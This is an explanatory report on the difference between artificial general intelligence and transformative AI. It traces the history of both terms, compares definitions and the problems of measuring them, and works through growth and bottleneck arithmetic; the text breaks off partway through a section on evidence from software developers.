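# Transformative AI and AGI: Two Different Concepts, and the Difficulty of Measuring General Intelligence

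## What the two terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at or above some human level. Its many definitions differ on which abilities count and which humans to compare against. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often confuse the two, but AGI usually refers to what a system can do, while TAI refers to its effect on the world.

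An AI system can be AGI or transformative without being both. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that beats nearly every adult on every test of reasoning, memory, learning and social understanding that psychologists can devise, but an hour of its work costs more than a specialist earns in a year. After a few demonstrations, nobody uses it. On most definitions this system is AGI, but it isn't transformative because it has had no wider effect. Now suppose another laboratory builds a cheap program that can only design catalysts. Over twenty years, chemical companies use its designs to remake the production of fertiliser, then fuels, then plastics and drugs. Nobody would call this program AGI, but it is transformative AI if the changes add up to something on the scale of the industrial revolution.

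### Where "AGI" came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating molecular factories, or an arms industry that AI ran without human workers, would push evenly matched powers into building up their arsenals and striking first. His argument depended on AI replacing people, so he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over from people at almost any point in "industrial or military operations" that would normally require human intelligence. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain,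 as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against human cognition, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look much more like a statement about minds.

Hardly anyone took the phrase up, and it spread only after it was coined again independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who now works at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General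 Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". Both titles stayed in use for a while. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter written for the book and put online in August 2002, still gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Goertzel considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. But that term implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess program like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Another attraction of "AGI" was that it recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel was never fully happy with "AGI", though. He pointed out that no real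 intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The name "AGI" was partly a protest against the direction of mainstream AI. An overview hosted at Temple University, *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how the field turned away from general-purpose thinking machines in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard, and settled on special-purpose solutions. The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with this "narrow AI", giving chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples of the latter. It loosely defines AGI systems as having some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Learning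 is the most important part of this definition, and Voss's chapter defines general intelligence by learning alone, as "the ability to learn anything".

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, has probably had more practical influence than any other. The company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition drops the earlier criteria of learning and self-understanding and instead compares systems with people at paid tasks.

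That is a bigger change than it may look. A system trained on every job in today's economy and then frozen, so that it never learns again, could satisfy the charter but would fail the book's definition on its central point, the ability to learn. A system that starts with no knowledge of any trade but can learn any new one in a week does well by Voss's standard, but whether it outperforms humans at most paid work depends on whether it is tested before or after that week.

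But Gubrud had already described machines replacing workers and officers in 1997, four years before Legg's email. The shift from learning to paid work occurred in the usage that descends from Goertzel's book, and even there the older idea survives. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes both the charter's definition and one based on acquiring new skills efficiently and solving problems outside a system's design and training. OpenAI's own wording has varied too. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of the economy. By 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company had issued a new set of principles with less about AGI and more about power.

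All these meanings are still in use, so it is hard to assess a claim to have reached AGI. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), observes that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He argues that part of the problem is that people treat generality and level of intelligence as one thing, though a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were barely articulate but, in the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, already general. Agüera y Arcas therefore dates AGI to those first models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, disagrees because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Bach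 is judging systems by how they learn, so showing that they can do paid work would not settle his objection.

### Why a grantmaker wanted another term

Holden Karnofsky wrote about AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that chooses causes partly by importance, meaning how many people an issue affects and how deeply. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he found it useful to ask what the most extreme scenario for any cause would be, even an unlikely one, and whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. For him those were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Most causes fail that comparison, but he thought AI might pass it, and he wanted a name for the kind of AI that would.

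The term "AGI" did not suit Karnofsky's purpose because the Wikipedia definition he quoted required a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and he could imagine AI that fell well short of this and still changed civilisation. For example, software that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did, perhaps in only a few important fields. He therefore defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that sets off a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also wrote a more detailed version, with conditions about research, jobs and AI-based technologies such as weapons. Neither version requires consciousness, emotions or any fixed list of human abilities.

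Karnofsky defined transformative AI this broadly for two reasons. First, AI with a few very powerful abilities might carry different risks and benefits from superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in virtually every domain) and still deserve attention. Second, he put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because there were many routes to it, not all of which involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. A definition limited to one route would have given him a lower probability, which would have been the wrong figure for a grantmaker to use.

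*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that terms like "human-level AI" and "AGI" all imply that human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve most of our concern. An earlier version, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, also notes that "transformative AI" had problems of its own, since some people already used it in a weaker sense than Karnofsky's, for changes on the scale of electricity.

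### A property and an event

A capability is a property of the system itself, so an examiner could in principle test for it before anyone uses the system. An impact is an event or a long series of events, and it also depends on the system's price, whether firms adopt it, what the law permits, and which other technologies are available. If regulators refuse to license the new chemical plants, or if nobody can supply the cheap hydrogen the process needs, the revolution doesn't happen, even though the catalyst program is still just as good at designing catalysts. If the law then changes, the revolution may begin without any change to the program.

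The same point holds for AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term in its overview of definitions, *AGI*, for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. METR leaves open whether such AI would lower wages or raise unemployment, because that depends on adoption rates, how fast capabilities advance and regulatory barriers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and staff then checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues distinguish three things that forecasters tend to mix up: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates, but by no means all of it, to people forecasting different things.

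Some definitions of AGI deliberately exclude impact. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), another Google DeepMind proposal, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues treat labour substitution and geopolitical effects as possible consequences of AGI's capabilities, and adopt the principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". As The Decoder summarises it, showing that a system can perform the required tasks at the required level should be enough, and real-world use should not be part of the definition. By this principle, the unaffordable system in the opening example is AGI without qualification.

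However, anyone testing a capability has to decide how much time, computing power and money the system may use, and a limit on cost would rule out the expensive system. Where Karnofsky's detailed definition refers to jobs, it sets such a limit by requiring the AI to do them for roughly what it would cost to employ people. He expected that anything deserving the name AGI would probably meet this condition. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about prices and does not follow from the meaning of "AGI".

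The charter's wording has elements of both a capability definition and an impact definition. "Outperform humans" describes an ability, but what counts as "economically valuable" depends on the market, which can change because of the system or for unrelated reasons. If machine translation becomes nearly free, translation may drop out of the economically valuable work used to judge the next system. Two identical systems examined ten years apart could then get different verdicts. It is also hard to decide which work should count and what "most" of it means. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have intended an impact definition. In the same charter, it predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", which suggests that it does not use AGI simply to mean AI with broad societal impact. The most natural reading is that the charter defines AGI by capability and uses economic value to select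 the tasks.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Finding out whether a system meets a definition requires a test. Designing one involves operationalisation, which means replacing a concept with a procedure that different people could carry out and get the same answer. A driving test is an example. Most people know roughly what it means to be able to drive, but a licensing authority needs a more precise standard, so it sends the candidate out with an examiner for a set time, with a list of faults and a limit on how many the candidate may commit. Two examiners in the same car should agree on the result even if they disagree about what good driving is.

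The written part of the test resembles a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Like many benchmarks, it is less useful if its questions are published, because candidates can learn the answers and little else. Burnell and colleagues therefore want AI tests to stay private, so that the questions cannot appear in a system's training data, and want an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

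A score of 43 out of 50 means little without a human baseline, which is the group of people whose results testers compare with the system's, together with the conditions those people worked under. In a driving test, a learner after thirty lessons, an average licence-holder and a rally driver would set very different standards, and so would the same driver by day and in fog. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and access to tools. If the baseline were specialists instead, the same system could fail a test it would otherwise pass.

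Someone who fails a driving test in a manual car may pass in an automatic with a parking camera, or on the third attempt. An AI model's results similarly depend on its harness, the software around it during a test, which includes its tools, memory, instructions and number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because testing a bare model reveals little about the product people will use. They admit that this is awkward, because the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

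The hardest of these ideas is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A candidate who has memorised every junction near the test centre may pass without a fault and still be a danger on a motorway at night. The examiner followed the procedure correctly, and any other examiner would have passed the candidate too. Agreement between examiners therefore shows that they have operationalised something, but not that it is the ability to drive. The same problem arises in AI when a test question has leaked into the training data, or when a system can solve a "reasoning" task by recall.

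Showing that AI is transformative takes statistics about society and an argument that AI caused the changes. Tests of an AI system's abilities can't provide this, just as a driving test can't measure how many people commute by car or die on the roads. Researchers have made much less progress in saying what would count as evidence of transformation than in saying what would count as evidence of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path to superintelligence, equates progress in AI with a rising expected score across a very broad set of tasks. It calls societal progress very important but treats the question of how to operationalise it as "(far) beyond the scope".

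## Defining AI by its effects on the world

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is easy to understand but hard to apply, because it doesn't specify how large a change must be to compare with the industrial revolution, or how much of the change AI has to cause. He therefore added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions.

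The science condition covers AI that could do all the work needed to develop another technology without help from human scientists. That technology must eventually become "widely credited" with being the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought such AI might well make faster progress alongside human scientists, and he specified unaided work only to distinguish it clearly from the AI of 2016. The jobs condition covers AI that could do the tasks in most of the world's full-time jobs, or in jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The technology condition covers any technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of a transition on the same scale.

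Only the technology condition depends entirely on what happens in the world. The jobs condition is about what AI is "capable of performing", so researchers with enough time and a good sample of jobs could check it before any employer had replaced anyone. The science condition requires both an ability and a technology that goes on to change history. This complicates the usual distinction between AGI, defined by its capabilities, and transformative AI, defined by its effects. In *Transformative AI*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry, plex, Yaakov T and Worley make this distinction but then quote the detailed definition in full, including the jobs condition, which doesn't require any effects.

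The jobs condition avoids one weakness of OpenAI's charter, under which the work that counts as economically valuable changes with the market. Karnofsky counts the tasks behind the jobs of 2016, so a job still counts after AI makes it worthless. Under his wording, AI can qualify by reaching either half of all jobs or half of all wages. Many of the world's workers do poorly paid manual work, while office work in rich countries earns a large share of the world's wages, so AI that could do only office work might meet the wage threshold long before the jobs threshold.

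He pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 for the same cost as people, but governments reserved those jobs for people. The AI would meet the jobs condition, but no revolution would follow. The catalyst program described earlier meets the rough definition if it sets off a large enough change. On a strict reading, however, it meets none of the three conditions, because it can't do the whole of a scientist's work or most people's jobs, and the new chemical plants don't have AI at their centre.

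Karnofsky used the detailed definition for his predictions, and he thought that anything meeting it would "quite likely" meet the rough one too. His estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was therefore partly a forecast of what AI would be able to do, though people usually quote it with the rough definition, as if it were a forecast of a revolution.

### How large a change, and when it counts

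Most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a note published by Karnofsky's organisation (now called Coefficient Giving). He suspected this was partly because of all the talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

To show the size of change he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the "second and third industrial revolutions".

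Muehlhauser's longer study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, provides the figures behind the charts. It estimates that global life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years over the whole pre-industrial period and then rose by about 36. It puts GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, at $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900, and $6,539 in 2000.

Muehlhauser acknowledges that these numbers have gaps. He found no usable long-run data on how happy people were or how much they trusted one another. The estimates of energy use and war-making capacity cover only the leading centres of Western and Eastern civilisation. War-making capacity is also an odd measure of well-being. He uses it as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods.

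Even with good data, "comparable" could mean several things. If it refers to the total change in living standards, there is a strong case that the twentieth century was a transition of its own, since GDP per person rose nearly tenfold between 1900 and 2000, compared with three- or fourfold between 1800 and 1900. If it refers to a change in the growth rate, the twentieth century stands out much less. Growth in GDP per person was close to zero before 1800, then averaged about 1.6% a year from 1850 to 1900 and 2.3% over the following century. A forecaster who looks at total change will therefore accept a slow transformation that one who looks for a change in the growth rate would reject.

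The timing of AI's effects also makes the definition hard to apply. In a footnote to the note for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser explains that he doesn't necessarily expect the effects to appear in full within a few decades, but that developments in that period might more or less "lock in" those effects. Similarly, the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. The word "precipitates" in the rough definition allows for this. AI could therefore already be transformative while all six measures still looked normal, and people at the time would have to argue about the future to establish that it was.

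### Three levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone try to clarify the many uses of "transformative". They begin with practical irreversibility. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has occurred, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity meets this test because hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill huge numbers of people. Nuclear weapons also meet it, because people now know how to make them.

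They then distinguish three levels of change by breadth, meaning how many parts of life the change affects, and extremity, meaning how large it is for its time. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, in their sense, could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also alter the basic measures of human progress, or reverse trends previously thought irreversible. Its historical counterparts are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

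Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's definition. Their plain "transformative AI" is much weaker, so two forecasters could give very different dates for "transformative AI" and both be right, if one means a change comparable to electricity and the other means one comparable to the industrial revolution. The narrow level is weaker still, and it sets no minimum for how much the change has to matter. Read literally, it might include an AI equivalent of the QWERTY keyboard, the paper's own example of a locked-in technology, which has survived since the 1870s although people now commonly regard it as a poor arrangement of keys. The surrounding discussion, which refers to warfare and state surveillance, suggests that they intended something more serious.

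All three levels cover AI with the "potential" to cause the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this word because nobody can be sure in advance whether a type of AI will have a given effect. That is reasonable for planning, but it makes the definition partly a claim about capability again, since a system could have the potential to transform society even if nobody ever used it. Potential is also harder to test than an ordinary capability, because an examiner would have to judge what prices, laws and institutions would allow.

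Other early definitions in their survey vary in the same way. One from 2018 covers AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and one from 2019 refers to long-term impacts that "may be" as profound as the industrial revolution. Another from 2018 doesn't mention impact and covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task without reaching superintelligence. Today's chatbots would easily satisfy that definition.

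### Putting a number on it

Ajeya Cotra used a more exact standard, economic growth, in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she describes it as AI "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The factor of ten comes from a past acceleration in the growth of world output, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would raise growth to between 20% and 30%.

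Writers on "explosive growth" usually set their threshold at 30% a year too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a 2025 interview that a world economy growing at 10% would be a better benchmark than a company's own claim to have reached AGI.

Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. An economy growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years | Significance |
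|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times | Upper end of recent world growth |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | Nadella's benchmark |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times | Lower end of Cotra's threshold |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | Upper end of Cotra's threshold, and the usual threshold for explosive growth |

At Cotra's threshold of 30% annual growth, an economy would almost quadruple in five years. Nadella's figure would be extraordinary for the world as a whole, but it is well short of a tenfold acceleration in growth.

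Economists have also proposed a threshold based on productivity growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times historical averages, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary. Total factor productivity is the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, so it rises when people find better ways of using the same workers and machines. The paper also lists nine areas that need study, from growth and income distribution to safety risks.

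This threshold is probably much lower than Cotra's. In the standard textbook model of growth, the long-run growth rate of output per worker equals total factor productivity growth divided by labour's share of income. Suppose productivity has historically grown 1% a year and labour receives two-thirds of income. Raising productivity growth to between 3% and 5% would then make output per worker grow by 4.5% to 7.5% a year and double in roughly 10 to 16 years. That growth would be remarkable, but much slower than doubling in under four years.

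If AI takes over much of the work and labour's share of income falls to one-fifth, productivity growth of 3% would mean 15% growth in output per worker. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models that extend to full automation of production, where machines can make more machines. They find that this alone would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower labour's share. A productivity threshold that looks modest today could therefore correspond to explosive growth, depending on how much human labour the economy still needs.

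Defining transformative AI by its effect on growth makes that effect hard to study, because AI that failed to speed up the economy would not count as transformative. Economists avoid this circularity by describing the technology separately from its effects. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that they asked participants in a 2025 conference to assume that a very powerful technology existed and work out the consequences. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains. This description defines the technology by its capabilities and leaves open whether growth would follow.

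Cotra's wording also depends on more than observed growth, because her forecast assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore qualify even if a ban kept actual growth at 3%, but not if it were too expensive for anyone to use profitably. Official statistics record only actual growth, so researchers would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the ban.

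### Measuring the effect

A definition based on AI's actual effects can be confirmed only after those effects occur. Lower thresholds would be easier for AI to meet but would take longer to confirm. An economy growing at 30% a year would more than double in three years, and nobody would mistake that for an ordinary boom. An economy growing at 4.5% a year would be 14% larger after three years, compared with 6% larger at 2% growth. A strong recovery from a recession could produce the same gap, so economists would want many more years of data.

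Economists must then show that AI caused the change, and they already face this problem. US productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but Syverson (2026) points out that the rise began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. It also coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses during the pandemic. But by 2025 AI investment was clearly visible in national statistics, and businesses have been adopting AI faster. Syverson concludes that AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and that its role becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Even if AI caused the entire increase, productivity growth would have risen by only about half, far below the multiple that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues require.

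Even two centuries of hindsight may not settle whether a technology caused a transformation. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the changes on his charts, but he calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine mattered by itself, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on that scale. They suggest that AI might be different because it is a method that gives rise to a cluster of technologies. But a wider cluster also makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from that of the chips, power stations and robots that go with it. Karnofsky avoids the need for proof with the phrase "widely credited", which relies on general opinion, but that opinion may take decades to form and can change.

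GDP could miss a transformation that was well under way, because it mostly counts what people pay for. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, GDP may fall even though the pupil learns more. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that GDP systematically misses unpriced digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Growth can also make a change look better than it feels to the people living through it. An LSE (2022) blog post about England describes how rising material living standards during early industrialisation did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours.

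Changes in power may not appear in GDP. Suppose a government used AI to watch every citizen and made organised opposition impossible. Output might grow at its usual 2% or 3%, but political life would have changed for generations. Karnofsky had surveillance in mind when he wrote the technology condition, but said that whether a leap in surveillance would count depended on the details. Muehlhauser's charts would at least show a fall in the share of people living in a democracy.

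A catastrophe is the clearest case of transformation without growth. If AI helped to cause a war that destroyed most of industrial civilisation, it would have caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, in the opposite direction. The rough definition includes this case because it doesn't require the transition to be good, but a definition based on observed growth or productivity would exclude it. The catastrophe's effects would have to be permanent, though. Muehlhauser notes that life expectancy quickly returned to its previous course after disasters such as the Black Death, and the test of practical irreversibility would also exclude such temporary disasters.

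Despite these problems, a late but meaningful measure may be better than an early and ambiguous one. Nadella's remark is partly persuasive because a company can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or choose a definition of AGI that its latest product meets, but it can't easily make the world economy grow at 10%. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on for AGI has a similar advantage. Growth also reflects something people care about for its own sake, which few test scores do. For an economic historian, or a government designing a tax that rises with growth, waiting a few years for reliable figures would do little harm.

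Waiting for clear figures is much worse for anyone who hopes to influence the outcome, because the important decisions may already be locked in by then. Forecasters and regulators therefore need an earlier sign, which in practice means a capability. Karnofsky combines effect and capability in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a later post on his blog Cold Takes. He describes transformative AI loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", but focuses on systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This capability works as an early sign only if automated research leads to transformation. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to doubt that it does, because in the models they review, automating research would accelerate a growth transformation but might not produce one by itself.

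## How each can happen without the other

### Transformation without AGI

A technology can have an enormous effect without any of the abilities people associate with intelligence. Nuclear weapons can't read, plan or learn, but they changed how great powers weigh the risks of going to war, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. These weapons didn't have to spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, because one bomb can destroy a city, and a few governments with bombs were enough to change how all the others behaved. A narrow AI could work in the same way. A program that could do nothing but find every submarine in the ocean from sonar recordings would undermine the nuclear deterrent of any country that hides its missiles at sea. By itself this would be narrowly transformative at most, and it would reach Karnofsky's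 standard only if it led to something much larger, such as a nuclear war.

AI may also need fewer abilities to cause harm than to cause growth. Production usually depends on many steps going well, and damaging one of them can do great harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which someone could misuse to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same AI might still lack the abilities needed to run a shop.

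Science is a more promising case. The research software that Karnofsky imagined might work only in chemistry and be very bad at managing staff, comforting a patient or negotiating a lease. It could still have a large effect because a discovery needs to happen only once. After one laboratory finds a cheap way to make fertiliser, every factory can use the recipe. People could run the factories, and they would also have to carry out the experiments if the software had no robots.

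Karnofsky included surveillance because AI could reduce the labour of interpreting large amounts of data. In a country of 50 million people who each spend an hour a day on the phone, police would need about three million full-time listeners to hear every call, since each call has two people on it. With a program that flags suspicious calls, police would no longer need someone to listen to every call, even though the program can't hold a conversation, learn a trade or make a plan. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought widespread surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough money, and that whether it permanently weakened people's ability to resist authoritarian governments would depend more on politics than on technology.

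In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a much broader route, which he called comprehensive AI services. In this scenario, companies build many specialised systems, perhaps one for translation, another for circuit design and another for managing warehouses, and automate more and more of the work of building new ones. No single system can work far outside its own field, but together they cover most tasks, and their effect comes from the total amount of work they take over. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, likewise expects that either very capable narrow systems or a set of such services could transform society without AGI.

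Whether Drexler's picture lacks AGI depends on what an examiner tests. Each service would fail a test of general ability, but the whole collection might pass if a customer could send it any task and get a good result. Drexler's own subtitle describes comprehensive services "as General Intelligence". His case shows that transformation doesn't require one general system, but it is weaker evidence that transformation could happen without any general ability. The submarine finder and the phone-call program are clearer examples of that.

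### From capability to output

The system described at the start of this report beat nearly every adult on psychological tests but changed nothing because it cost too much. Several other things can also stop a capable system from affecting the economy, even one that can prepare a company's tax return as well as a good accountant can.

If an accountant charges $400 for a job that takes an AI $600 of computing power, companies will keep the accountant. Computing gets cheaper, so this obstacle may be temporary. But developers can often improve a system's results by letting it work longer or make more attempts, and a laboratory trying to set a record on a test may spend far more per task than any customer would.

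The AI must also be reliable. Suppose a return takes 50 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never catches its own mistakes and they occur independently, only about 61% of its returns will be correct. Someone has to check all of them, and if checking takes three-quarters as long as doing the work, the company saves only a quarter of the accountant's time. At 99.9% per step, about 95% of returns would be correct, and the company might decide to check only a sample. A small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase how much labour the AI replaces.

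The law may still require a licensed accountant to sign the return. AI companies also need permission to build data centres. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They call research "automatable" when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, and they point out that companies might still employ people for such work because of regulation or slow adoption.

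Next, companies have to adopt the system. Convergence Analysis separates the date when someone develops transformative AI from the date when it transforms society, but thinks the gap could be short. It cites an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. But connecting an AI to a company's bank accounts and deciding who is responsible for its mistakes take much longer than trying a free chatbot.

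Even a company that uses the AI every day may gain little until it reorganises. If the AI prepares a tax return in an hour but the finance department still collects receipts once a quarter, the return won't be ready much sooner. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general purpose technologies often don't raise productivity substantially until many complementary innovations like these have been made.

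Finally, total output depends on how much of the economy the AI affects and how much the economy still needs everything else. If tax returns were free, more accountants would be available for other work, but there wouldn't be many more houses. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back production "weak links".

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose making a product takes ten one-hour tasks, and no task can replace another. A hundred hours of work then makes ten products. If AI does five of the tasks for free and the workers move to the other five, a hundred hours makes twenty products. Output doubles, but automating those tasks adds no further growth once the change is complete. Spread over ten years, a doubling is growth of about 7% a year. If AI does nine of the ten tasks, a hundred hours makes a hundred products. That is a tenfold increase,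 or about 26% a year over the same period. Karnofsky's standard and the growth thresholds based on it are therefore much easier to reach at 90% automation than at 50%.

This calculation assumes that AI costs nothing, that workers are equally good at every task, that the total number of hours doesn't change, and that materials, energy and customers don't run out. The second assumption matters most. If the people who did the first five tasks can't do the others, those other tasks still get only fifty hours of work, and the factory still makes ten products. AI has then put half the workers out of a job without raising output.

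In practice, producers can partly replace one task with another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might order more scans and do less exploratory surgery. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly producers shift towards a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. At σ = 0, they use tasks in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while everything else stays where it is, output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ). If workers are equally productive at every task and can all move to the remaining ones, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

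| Share of tasks AI makes free | σ | Output if freed workers can't move | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 0 | No change | 10 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, because the economy can make do with less and less of any task that remains scarce. Jones and Tonetti think such values are unrealistic and set σ at 0.3. In their model, if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, roughly the part that can be done remotely on a computer, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. This labour accounts for about a third of GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3.

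These figures are surprisingly small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the other inputs fixed. That is reasonable for the first year or two, but over twenty years many former office workers would find other work, and builders and nurses would be less scarce. The table shows that the movement of workers can matter as much as how much AI automates, and neither depends on the AI alone.

### Evidence from software and business

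Software offers the best available test of whether AI capability turns into output, because programmers adopted AI earlier than most workers and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who was using AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened afterwards. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by the time of the study.

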